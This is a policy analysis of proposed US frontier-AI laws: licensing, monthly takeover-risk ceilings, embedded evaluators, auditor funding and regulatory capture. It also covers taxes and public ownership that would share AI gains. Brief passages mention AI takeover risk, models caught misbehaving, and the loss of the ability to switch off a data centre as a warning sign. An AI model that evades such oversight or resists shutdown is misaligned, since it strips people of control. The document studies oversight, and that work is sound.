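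The July bill covered developers that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and based their duties on their revenue and spending on AI. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary that treats the bill as the core of a longer draft from June, puts about five companies in the top tier. These companies would have to work with verifiers licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026).

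The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress’s Best* praises the bill for keeping technical standards out of the statute, where they would soon be out of date. But the revised bill sets no binding federal safety standards, so even an independent verifier may have no firm basis for failing a model. The June draft addressed this problem. As the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* describes it, a federal testing centre would define acceptable risk, verifiers would report to it at least twice a year, and a state or federal attorney general could go to court over a product that a verifier found too dangerous.

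Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3. It is the only one of the three with a full licensing system, so it puts the heaviest burden of proof on developers before release. But if developers needed a licence only for release, they could keep using an unapproved model to build the next one.

The SAFE AI Act does the most to address that problem. It would let the regulator require companies to keep capability growth within set bounds and to maintain meaningful human oversight of their research. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let the regulator ban fully automated AI research. The sponsors are still asking for comments on their draft, which also contains the liability rule described earlier. The Act is the only one of the three proposals with sponsors from both parties.

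The act's main weakness is timing. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start after 18 months. If Congress passed the act in March 2027, they would apply from September 2028. AI may well have surpassed human AI researchers by then, if the forecasters who analysed California's SB 27 are right. During those 18 months, the Secretary could halt a dangerous model but would lack the embedded evaluators meant to find it. The July FRONTIER Act was faster on paper, since it gave officials 180 days to write the main rules.

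The three proposals would not override stronger state laws, which is a big change since the summer. The June draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The narrower July bill would still have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures. The Senate negotiators' draft in September would also have overridden state AI laws.

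### Federal review without a statute

The government already reviews frontier models. A few days before the June draft appeared, President Trump signed an executive order setting up voluntary reviews of new models. The Commerce Department's testing centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

"Voluntary" may understate the pressure on developers. Hashim and colleagues say that by requiring approval before release, the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise what the Trump administration does now. After the restrictions on Claude Fable 5 in June, a developer has good reason to cooperate. But no statute sets out what a developer waiting for informal approval must prove, how long officials may take or where it can appeal. A licensing law could make the process both stricter and fairer for developers.

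### A ceiling on monthly risk

A regulator that can refuse approval still needs a standard for deciding when to do so. The AI Futures Project thinks the ideal standard would be a limit on risk itself. Several outside organisations would get employee-level access to each frontier developer and estimate the risk that the developer will cause an existential catastrophe over a coming period. The regulator would take a weighted average of the estimates, using the same weights for every company, and require each company's average to stay below a ceiling.

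Unlike a compute cap, this would reward a developer for anything that made its work safer. The developer could switch to a method that was ten times less efficient but easier to monitor, or stop using a model it had caught misbehaving. It could also advance quickly when it had strong evidence that doing so was safe.

As an illustration, the group suggests a risk ceiling of roughly 1% per company per month. It starts from the earlier assumption that regulation could cut the chance of an irreversible AI takeover from 75% to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. The group assumes the dangerous period would last 18 months at full speed. Over that time, three companies that each run a 1% monthly risk would reach a combined risk of about 42%. If regulation stretched the period to 30 months, the combined risk would be about 60%, and keeping it at 40% would require a monthly ceiling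 of about 0.57%. The group would also let the limit vary, since the early months are probably safer than the later ones.

Any such number is hard to defend. The Federal Aviation Administration limits the chance of a catastrophic failure in an aircraft to one in a billion per flight hour. A 1% risk per month is about 14,000 times as high per hour, and the disaster could kill everyone instead of the people on one plane. A government that adopted the ceiling would be officially permitting that risk, and its best defence would be that the risk is even higher without a ceiling.

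Nobody could easily check the estimates either. An assessor who puts a company's risk of disaster at 1% a month gives it an 89% chance of getting through a year without one, while an assessor who puts the risk at 0.1% gives it a 99% chance. A year without disaster is therefore little evidence of which assessor is right. The assessors would also have to agree on what counts as a takeover. If the definition requires a billion deaths, the government may lose the power to respond long before it is met. An earlier sign, such as a chief executive no longer being able to switch off the company's data centre, is more useful but harder to define.

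The weight given to each assessor could affect the result as much as the evidence does. Suppose three assessors estimate a company's monthly risk at 0.2%, 0.6% and 3%. With equal weights, the average is about 1.3% and the company fails. If the government cuts the most worried assessor's weight to 20% and splits the rest equally, the average falls to 0.92% and the company passes. Companies would have a strong incentive to lobby over the choice of assessors. The AI Futures Project also warns that a hostile government could punish a company through a biased assessment, which would be much harder to prove than favouritism in enforcing a compute cap.

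Assessors could more easily defend estimates of how much a precaution would reduce the risk than estimates of the total risk. If every assessor thinks a precaution would halve the risk, the weighted average of their estimates also halves, however much weight each assessor gets. A regulator could use such judgments to decide which precautions to require, even if it didn't trust anyone's estimate of the total.

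### Inspectors inside the company

All of these rules depend on someone knowing what happens inside a developer. The AI Futures Project describes several levels of access an auditor might have. At the lowest, the auditor reads only what the company publishes. With more access, it can also question the company and ask it to run tests, as METR did for its Frontier Risk Report. An auditor with employee-level access can search internal systems itself. An embedded evaluator works inside the company and could in principle also measure how the company uses its chips.

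Amodei considers embedded evaluators the key to verifying any promise to slow down. They would see a model during training, so they could notice a problem months before a test at release. Anthropic has given METR employee-level access and begun working with embedded evaluators, which is more than any law requires. But the company decided what to redact from METR's October assessment, and no statute prevents it from ending the arrangement.

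The bank supervisors whom Amodei cites as a precedent have a mixed record. In 2012, JPMorgan Chase lost more than $6 billion on trades made in London. Its federal regulator had dozens of examiners based at the bank, but they missed the danger until it was too late. Examiners at Silicon Valley Bank found serious problems but didn't get them fixed in time, and the bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed in 2023. An evaluator at an AI company could fail in either way, and its findings are more likely to go unfixed if it can't report to someone with the power to give the company orders.

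Several politicians want to make inspection compulsory. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) calls for "truly independent monitors" inside every company. In December, California lawmakers proposed stationing independent safety auditors at the developers of the most advanced models, according to PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026).

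The Super Intelligence Force, a federal task force that President Trump announced in October, has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31. Companies that signed the White House accord had already agreed to external assessment, so the deadline mainly speeds this up. It may also make them settle for whichever auditors are available. News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that few organisations have the skills and that demand is growing because California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits.

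### Who pays the auditor

A developer that hires its own auditor can also replace it. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on tests by the companies or by vendors they select. It proposes a clearinghouse to handle accreditation and funding. If the clearinghouse also assigned auditors to companies, an auditor would have no reason to please a particular client.

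Pollution auditing provides good evidence for this approach. In the Indian state of Gujarat, economists including Esther Duflo ran an experiment with the auditors who check factories for pollution. Some factories chose and paid their auditors as usual. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. The assigned auditors were much less likely to pass factories that broke the limits, and those factories then polluted less. Pollution is easier to measure than the danger from an AI model, so rechecking would be harder, but changing who pays the auditors should work for AI too.

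The government could also do the testing itself. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that with only about five frontier developers, this could be faster and more independent than building a private testing industry. The drawback is that every company would then depend on one agency's judgment.

Some people will distrust even evaluators that are independent of developers. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports attacks on some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has funded a lot of work on AI risk. People who worry about catastrophe are more likely to learn how to test for it, so a rule that excluded them would leave very few experts. Using several evaluators with different views, and publishing their disagreements, seems better than looking for one that everyone trusts.

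### What employees can report

Employees know things that an evaluator may never think to ask about. The AI Futures Project thinks that staff interviews and whistleblower protections might suffice to enforce a compute rule if penalties were harsh enough. Large-scale cheating would involve many people, and any of them could report it.

California already protects employees who report serious dangers, and the June federal draft would have banned retaliation, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). But protection from being fired doesn't prevent other consequences of speaking up, such as a fall in the value of an employee's shares or trouble finding work at another developer.

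A reward could offset this. The Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10–30% of what it collects in large cases. If Congress applied the same rule to a $1 million daily fine, an employee who exposed a six-month violation could receive between $18 million and $54 million. Such rewards might encourage some false reports, but an embedded evaluator could check them quickly.

### The race between the regulator and the lobby

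Even a well-informed regulator may end up serving the industry it oversees, which economists call regulatory capture. Steven Callander and Hongyi Li describe regulating a new industry as a race in which the regulator learns more about the technology over time, while the industry grows and its lobby becomes more powerful.

An invented example shows why waiting for full knowledge can be a mistake. Suppose a regulator learns another fifth of what it needs to know each year. Its chance of getting a rule past the industry is 90% in the first year and falls by 20 percentage points a year as the lobby grows. If a rule's value is proportional to the regulator's knowledge, its expected value is 18% of the ideal in the first year, 28% in the second, 30% in the third, 24% in the fourth and 10% in the fifth. The regulator should therefore act in the third year, when it knows only 60% of what it needs.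 If its chance of success fell twice as fast, it should act in the second.

Accidents can interrupt this pattern. Between June and December 2026, the main House proposals changed from overriding state laws to leaving stronger state laws in place, even as AI companies became richer. Hashim and colleagues call the change "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". That summer's break-ins were probably a major cause. A legislature may therefore get several chances to act, but it can't count on the next one coming before a much worse accident.

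### Rules that suit the incumbents

Large companies sometimes want strict rules because smaller rivals can't afford to follow them. CSIS notes that OpenAI advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023. The June draft applied to developers with more than $50 million in revenue, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. A licence costing $50 million a year would take all the revenue of a company at that threshold, but only about 0.3% of what Anthropic earned in the first half of 2026 alone.

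This is a good reason to exempt small companies, or to scale duties with spending as the July FRONTIER Act did. It is a weaker reason to reject licensing, because chip costs already keep out many more competitors than paperwork costs would.

Recent lobbying also suggests that developers may prefer weak rules to strict ones that hurt their rivals. In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judges the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it might make it legally harder than it is today to stop a dangerous release. He thinks the company put its business interests ahead of its safety concerns. Anthropic has publicly supported tougher measures, including the pacing law Amodei outlined in November, so one leaked draft isn't conclusive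 evidence of what it wants. The draft still shows why legislators shouldn't let even a safety-minded company write the details of the law.

### Political misuse and the case for a lighter law

An official who can approve models can also reward friends and punish critics. During its dispute with Anthropic, the Trump administration barred the federal government from using the company's products. A president with control over licences could have threatened Anthropic's whole business.

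The testing centre's independence is already in doubt. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that the White House recently asked CAISSI officials to report informally to one of its offices, although the centre is supposed to be an independent division of the Commerce Department. Published standards, written reasons for each refusal and quick access to a court would make misuse harder. They wouldn't prevent it entirely, since a developer could lose its lead during even a three-month court case.

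Supporters of light-touch regulation can therefore argue that a weak regulator is less worth capturing and less dangerous in the wrong hands. They also worry that regulation will harm innovation. In a draft statute, Ball argues that differing state rules on how developers design, train and test models are especially hard on startups and open-source projects. He would give developers one national framework and leave states in charge of how people use AI. If officials know little about the technology, a law used mainly to collect evidence will also do less damage when they are wrong.

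A large coalition thinks transparency is no longer enough. In a September letter, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organisations, including Consumer Reports and Common Sense Media, asked the Senate for binding standards set by the government and for independent audits before companies deploy models, even internally. The public can learn through transparency that a developer is taking a serious risk, but transparency gives nobody the power to stop the developer.

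The government restricted Fable 5 without any statute on frontier AI, so the argument about misuse also rests on a false assumption, that a government needs a licensing law to control releases. A law with clear standards and a right of appeal could restrain developers and also limit how officials treat the ones they dislike.

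## Sharing the gains from AI

Blocking dangerous models does not determine who profits from the safe ones. Redistribution moves part of the income or ownership created by AI from its owners to the wider public. Some supporters want it to compensate people for lost jobs or for the risks they bear, while others want it to change developers' decisions, but a policy can achieve one aim without the other.

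### Paying the public and changing the developer's choice

The developer in the earlier example earns 10 billion dollars by releasing now and 8 billion by releasing after six months of testing. A 30% profit tax would leave it with 7 billion or 5.6 billion. After subtracting the small part of the harm it expects to pay for, it would have 6.9 billion if it released now and 5.575 billion if it waited, so it would still release now. The public would collect 3 billion in tax but face an expected harm of 20 billion. The tax would have to exceed 96% before the developer preferred to wait. A rule requiring six months of testing would change the developer's decision without raising any money.

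A tax can do more when firms are racing. In the two-firm example, the winner gets a prize of 100 and a disaster costs each firm 100. If a tax halves the prize, two careful firms each expect 18.75, and a firm that went fast alone would expect only 15, so neither has a reason to speed up. But if both are already going fast, each expects zero, and a firm that slowed down alone would expect to lose 7.5, so neither has a reason to slow down alone. A tax of about 27% would be enough to keep two careful firms from speeding up, but it would take a tax of about 86% to make one firm slow down while the other kept racing.

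The tax works in this example because it reduces the prize but not the loss from a disaster. That assumption is reasonable if the owners fear for their lives or their other wealth. If they could lose only future profits, a 30% tax would reduce the loss too, and going fast alone would still be better than staying careful (32.9 versus 29.75).

Gan's model of the race supports the same conclusion. In that model, how much developers hurry depends on the prize's share of the industry's total value. A flat tax on all profits doesn't change that share, but a heavier tax on the winner's extra profit would reduce it. If such a tax halved the share, each of three developers would accept a month's delay that removed 4.5% of the danger, whereas without the tax they would require 8.3%.

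The table compares the main ways of raising the money.

| Instrument | What it takes a share of | Who pays | Main way to avoid it | Effect on the speed of AI research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit tax | Company profits | Developers and their shareholders | Booking profits abroad | Small, unless it shrinks the prize for winning |
| Consumption tax | Household spending | Shoppers, through sellers | Unreported sales | Very small |
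| Token tax | Sales of AI output | AI companies, which may raise prices | Running a model privately | Small, and it may free up chips for research |
| Chip tax | Chips, or the power they use | Owners of data centres | Building abroad | Slows research if the rate is high |
| Windfall clause | Profits above a very high level | Developers that signed | Changing the promise | Small, unless rivals sign too |
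| Public shareholding | Ownership of the company | Existing shareholders | Moving abroad before the law passes | Depends on how the government votes |

### Which taxes still work when wages shrink

Korinek and Lockwood, in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, ask how governments could raise money if machines did almost all valuable work. They leave aside taxes meant to steer developers. Governments in rich countries now depend heavily on taxing wages, and the most that a wage tax can raise, as a share of national output, is

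(1 − *α*) / (1 + *ε*(1 − *α*)).

Here *α* is the share of output that goes to the owners of capital, and *ε* measures how much people cut their hours when their take-home pay falls. If *ε* is 0.5 and workers receive two thirds of output, the maximum is 50%. If workers receive only a fifth, it is 18%, less than the roughly 25% of output that American governments collect in tax today. Output might be much larger by then, so revenue wouldn't necessarily fall in dollars, but people without wages would need much more help.

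Korinek and Lockwood would rely mainly on consumption taxes as long as people still do most of the consuming. A steady 25% consumption tax has the same effect as a 20% tax on both wages and existing wealth, so it reaches people who live off AI shares. It also doesn't penalise saving. Under this tax, someone with 100 dollars could buy 80 dollars' worth of goods today, or earn 5% interest and buy 84 dollars' worth next year, which is 5% more. A 20% tax on interest would reduce that gain to 4%.

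Korinek and Lockwood pair a consumption tax with an equal payment to everyone, because poor people pay the tax too. The tax has practical limits, since sellers hide transactions and people do more for themselves at home. Korinek and Lockwood calculate that replacing all American taxes would take a rate of about 37.5%.

Their advice on taxing profits depends on why a profit is high. Suppose investors will build a data centre only if they expect to earn 8%, and it earns 20%. Economists call the 8% the normal return and the other 12 points a rent. Taxing the normal return discourages building, but taxing the rent doesn't, because the investors would have built anyway.

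Rents are hard to distinguish from normal returns when investments are risky. Suppose ten start-ups each raise $1 billion, nine fail, and the tenth returns $11 billion. The winner's profit looks like a rent, but investors who backed all ten earned only 10%. If the government took half of the winner's $10 billion profit and gave the losers nothing back, those investors would lose $4 billion overall. To avoid distorting investment, the government therefore has to share losses as well as gains.

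Economists like taxes on rents because they raise money without changing behaviour. When developers are racing to capture those rents, however, a tax on them could give each developer less reason to hurry while still leaving AI worth building. Of all the taxes in the table, this one therefore has the best chance of achieving both aims. It would be hard to collect, because multinational companies can transfer ownership of software and other intangible assets to affiliates in low-tax countries, and most of what a frontier developer owns, apart from its chips, is easy to move in this way.

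Korinek and Lockwood also consider a later stage, in which AI systems own most capital and reinvest nearly everything they earn. A consumption tax would then miss most of the economy, so the government would have to tax the capital itself. In their simplest model, the best yearly tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, or about 4%. If AI capital grew from 1,000 to 1,200 in a year, people would receive 48 and the AI systems would keep 1,152. Under a different assumption about how people value future consumption, the best tax rate is about 11%. The model gives no weight to the AI systems' own welfare and assumes that a government could still make them pay.

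### Taxing tokens

A token tax is a charge on tokens, the pieces of text that a model processes. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose collecting it at the point of sale as a percentage of the price. With a 10% tax, an AI company would owe ten cents on each dollar of tokens it sold and might pass some of that on to its customers. Small AI companies would be exempt.

The tax is attractive mainly because it depends on where the customer is. A developer can move its servers or headquarters to a low-tax country, but it would still owe Greece tax on the tokens it sold to people in Greece.

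Irwin and colleagues worry that companies will under-report their sales. A company can split the same text into tokens in several ways, hide the tokens a model uses for reasoning, or secretly substitute a cheaper model. They propose that cloud providers check the reported token count against their own records. If that failed, officials would charge a standard amount based on average use, and as a last resort auditors would examine how the model had produced its output. Researchers haven't yet solved the technical problems with the first two methods, so for now only the most intrusive one would work. A tax on the price may need less elaborate checks, because officials already know how to audit invoices.

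A company that runs a freely available model on its own chips buys no tokens, so it would owe nothing under a tax on token sales. Taxing this kind of use is harder, and Irwin and colleagues suggest tracking advanced chips through an international registry, which governments would have to build first.

They also argue that tokens are a steadier tax base than computing operations. If a developer finds a way to produce the same text with half the operations, the revenue from a tax on operations halves, but the revenue from a fixed tax per token stays the same. However, the tax they propose is a percentage of the price, and prices fall too. Anthropic's price for a million output tokens fell by 60% between Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Fable 5, so a 10% tax on those tokens would have raised $5 instead of $12.50.

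Irwin and colleagues follow Korinek and Lockwood in exempting businesses from the tax so that it doesn't discourage investment. A student who pays for a chatbot would owe the tax, while a bank that replaced its call centre with AI would not. The exemption fits badly with one of their reasons for taxing automation, which is that employers now pay less tax on a machine than on a worker.

A bill from Representative Greg Casar has the opposite emphasis. In The American Prospect, Casar argued that an AI tax should both slow job losses and pay for a jobs programme, and it can slow job losses only if it costs employers enough to affect their decisions. His AI Tax and Work Protection Act, introduced in August, would tax tokens at a rate linked to the unemployment rate, according to Thomson Reuters. The money would go to housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care (Osmonbekov,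 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). The link to unemployment would raise more money when more people needed work, but it would give a single employer little extra reason to keep its staff, because one company's layoffs barely move the national rate.

No version of the tax would do much to slow frontier research, because a developer sells no tokens, and so owes no tax, when it uses its own model. If the tax reduced customer demand, the developer could move its spare chips to capability research, as it could when a regulator delays a release. But the developer would also have less revenue to buy more chips, so in the long run the tax could speed up or slow down research.

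### Taxing chips

A tax on chips covers internal research as well as sales. Korinek and Lockwood treat it as a tax on productive capital and would avoid it while humans still do most of the consumption. If a government did impose one, they would exempt AI development. Someone who wanted to slow the AI race would do the reverse, taxing chips used for capability research and exempting those used to serve customers. That would require the same kind of compute records as a research cap.

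The taxes legislators have proposed are too small to slow AI research. Representative Andrea Salinas wants to charge large data centres one cent per kilowatt-hour of electricity, which she expects to raise $1.76 billion a year, Thomson Reuters reports. An advanced AI chip costs tens of thousands of dollars, and if it draws 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling, the tax would be about $130 a year. Senator Elizabeth Warren has also called for a tax on data centres' energy use, along with a wealth tax and a minimum corporate tax, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Artificial Intelligence Becomes Ripe Target for Taxes*. A rate high enough to slow research would give developers a strong reason to build abroad.

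### Promises to share a windfall

A developer can also adopt a windfall clause, which is a promise to give away part of any extreme profit. For example, a company might commit to share half of its yearly profit above 1 trillion dollars. It would owe nothing today and 200 billion dollars in a year when it earned 1.4 trillion. A company gives up little by making this promise while such profits seem unlikely. It could direct the money to people anywhere in the world.

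A developer's promise to share its profits is also easier to make than to keep. In 2019, OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with any excess going to its nonprofit. It removed the cap when it restructured in 2025, by which time investors had begun to think the cap might limit their returns. The nonprofit received shares instead.

A windfall clause would slow a race only if all the competitors signed it. Suppose one firm in the two-firm example promises to give away half of its prize and its rival promises nothing. The rival still does better by going fast, and the firm that signed then does better by going fast too than by being careful alone. A law could bind both firms, but that law would be a progressive profit tax.

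### Public ownership

Governments can take shares instead of cash. In June, U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which would give a public fund half of every company that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI, including chipmakers and data-centre operators as well as developers. Companies with other large businesses would have to separate them from their AI business. Each company would issue the fund as many new shares as it already had, so it would pay no cash, but its existing owners' stakes would halve. Sanders's office estimates the fund's value at $7 trillion (*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*).

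If the fund held its shares without voting them, the release-or-wait developer would still release, since its private owners would expect half of 9.9 billion from releasing and half of 7.975 billion from waiting. The fund's votes could change that decision. A seven-person commission would use them to promote public safety, workers' welfare and other goals, and would put representatives on company boards who could lawfully put public safety ahead of profit. With exactly half of the votes, the fund could block a shareholder decision but not pass one alone.

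An owner of half of each racing firm would share in both firms' losses, so it would have good reason to end the race, as a merged company would. But the bill bars the commission from using its votes in any way that coordinates competing companies. This protects customers from a government-run cartel. The ban could also prevent the commission from asking every developer to slow down at once, which may be the most useful thing it could do for safety.

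The bill might also slow AI by making it more expensive for companies to raise money. The tax would apply again whenever a company issued new shares, though Sanders describes it as one-time. Suppose a company worth $100 billion, half of it owned by the fund, sells $10 billion of shares and is then worth $110 billion. It has to give the fund as many new shares as it sells, so the fund's half grows from $50 billion to $55 billion at the expense of the existing private owners. On the same terms, Anthropic's $79 billion share sale in November would have cost its existing private owners almost $40 billion. Companies would probably raise less money for chips, or borrow it instead.

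The fund could distribute 5% of its value each year, which on $7 trillion is $350 billion, or slightly more than $1,000 for every American. But payouts could not require the fund to sell shares, so most of the cash would have to come from dividends, which companies pay to all their shareholders. Companies would have to pay out $700 billion for the fund to receive $350 billion. By comparison, the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) puts AI-related investment in the United States at close to $600 billion this year. The promised payments would either arrive late or take a lot of money away from building AI. The Research Service also expects that companies might challenge the law as unconstitutional.

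Fortune (2026) reports that Sam Altman told Sanders he also wanted the public to own part of AI companies but couldn't support 50%. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Sam Altman Floats Plan to Give US Govt 5% OpenAI Stake* reports that he later suggested every leading American developer contribute a 5% stake to a national fund modelled on Alaska's. Tom's Hardware found no sign that Google, Meta or Anthropic would join. At their autumn valuations, 5% of OpenAI and Anthropic together would be worth about $145 billion. A fund that paid out 5% of that each year could give every American about $21 a year.

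President Trump has discussed voluntary stakes with the industry, but by July the administration had published no details. Britain launched a £500 million AI fund in 2026, but its purpose is to support domestic start-ups and reduce dependence on foreign AI.

Korinek and Lockwood see public shareholdings as insurance. If AI falls short of expectations, the shares earn little, but the government can still tax wages. If AI replaces most workers, revenue from wage taxes falls while the shares gain value. This is a good argument for the government to acquire some shares early, which it can do without controlling the companies.

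### What developers have offered

OpenAI published policy ideas in April. Besides a public wealth fund, they include higher taxes on capital gains, corporate income or "sustained AI-driven returns", and possibly taxes related to automated labour (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory".

Anthropic (2026) published an Economic Policy Framework in June that links policies to the level of unemployment. At about 5% unemployment, Anthropic would give every American an investment account that could hold shares in AI companies. The government has already created such accounts for newborns, but they can hold only index funds. At about 10%, Anthropic would expand unemployment insurance and support rules on how quickly companies replace workers, as long as the rules bind every company. If unemployment passed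 its historical peaks, the government would need new revenue. The framework lists possible taxes on capital gains, consumption and AI use but doesn't yet advocate any.

The accounts need to start early because they grow slowly, and Anthropic admits that they wouldn't cushion job losses in the near term. The rules on replacing workers would delay employers' use of AI, but developers could keep improving their frontier models at full speed.

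In June, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said that if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour, governments might need to fund a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, by taxing "relevant companies" or raising the capital gains tax (Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income* (2026)). Anthropic has so far committed $350 million to policy research and fellowships, about 2% of its revenue in the first half of the year. It says it is willing to pay its "fair share" but hasn't named a tax rate.

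Direct payments don't affect a developer's incentives, so any change in its behaviour has to come from the tax that funds them. Korinek and Lockwood would generally pay people whether or not they work. They cite research that supports tying payments to work only if work has benefits people overlook, such as structure in their day or closer ties between neighbours. Casar's jobs programme makes sense if those benefits are large. Payments alone are simpler and also reach people who can't work.

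### If profits vanish or companies leave

Many of these proposals assume that AI companies will make enormous profits, but competition could eliminate those profits. Suppose a service costs $10 to supply and is worth $100 to a customer. At a price of $60, the company makes $50, and a 50% profit tax raises $25. If competitors push the price down to $12, the tax raises $1. The customer now gains $88 instead of $40, so the public as a whole is better off. But a worker who lost a job to the service may not have the income to benefit from the lower price.

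If low prices kept AI developers' profits small, windfall clauses and public shareholdings would raise little money. A broad consumption tax would raise more, because customers would spend their savings on other things. Small profits would also give developers less reason to race.

Companies might also leave. Critics of the Sanders bill told The Center Square that it would drive AI companies offshore. Irwin and colleagues cite evidence that innovative companies and inventors move in response to taxes. A frontier developer would find it harder to leave than a software start-up, since it needs huge data centres, American chips and thousands of specialists. But Congress would have to debate a 50% levy for months, and companies could begin to move before it passed. Even after it passed, investors who feared a second levy might back a new company abroad. Taxes based on where customers live avoid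 most of this problem.

### People in other countries

A fund that pays every American $1,000 a year, about $350 billion in total, does nothing for a call-centre worker in the Philippines who loses a job to an American model. If the same money went to everyone in the world, each person would receive about $44 a year. American voters are unlikely to support sharing it worldwide, and most proposals in Congress don't attempt to.

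Token and consumption taxes would at least let other countries collect money from AI use by their own residents. Irwin and colleagues consider this a main advantage, because a few rich countries have most of the chips and nearly all the leading developers. But the United States has threatened tariffs against countries that taxed its digital companies, and it might do so again. Irwin and colleagues suggest that countries act together, as the European Union did with its privacy law. A poor country with few paying users would still raise very little. It might also struggle to distribute the money, since only 52% of the world's people have any social protection, according to a figure Anthropic cites.

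### A government that needs the money

A government that profits from AI might be less willing to slow it down. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) points out that a 2% stake in a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion, which would give the government a financial reason to help the company grow. The American Action Forum warns that a government shareholder might also protect incumbents from new competitors.

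The Congressional Research Service notes that the US government reportedly let Nvidia and AMD export restricted chips in exchange for a share of the proceeds. Amodei's plan for pacing AI relies on export controls to keep China from catching up, so a deal like this could make it harder for American developers to slow down.

Voters could develop the same interest. Alaska's yearly oil dividend fell from $3,284 a person in 2022 to $1,000 in 2025. If Americans depended on a similar payment from AI companies, a pause that lowered share prices would cut their income too, and a politician who proposed a pause would have to justify that loss to them.

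Irwin and colleagues worry that a government living on AI revenue might neglect its citizens, as governments living on oil revenue can, because it wouldn't need them as taxpayers. They conclude that legislators should pass token taxes soon, while governments still depend on workers. An early tax would raise money for the public, but it wouldn't by itself stop a later government from spending the money on something else.

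A government that earns income from a harmful product may still regulate it. Governments tax cigarettes heavily and also restrict who may buy them and where people may smoke. The size of the income also affects the willingness to regulate. A $60 billion stake that paid 5% would earn $3 billion a year, a trivial sum for a federal government that spends about $7 trillion. The $350 billion from Sanders's fund would be about 5% of federal spending, enough to make officials hesitate to order a pause.

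A fund can reduce this dependence by gradually selling its AI shares and buying shares in other industries. Norway's oil fund, which manages over $2 trillion, invests in thousands of companies to make the country less dependent on oil, according to Prospect. A diversified AI fund could keep paying people while a regulator halted a dangerous model. But the fund would lose shareholder votes as it sold its AI shares, so a government that wanted to slow developers down would have to do so by law.
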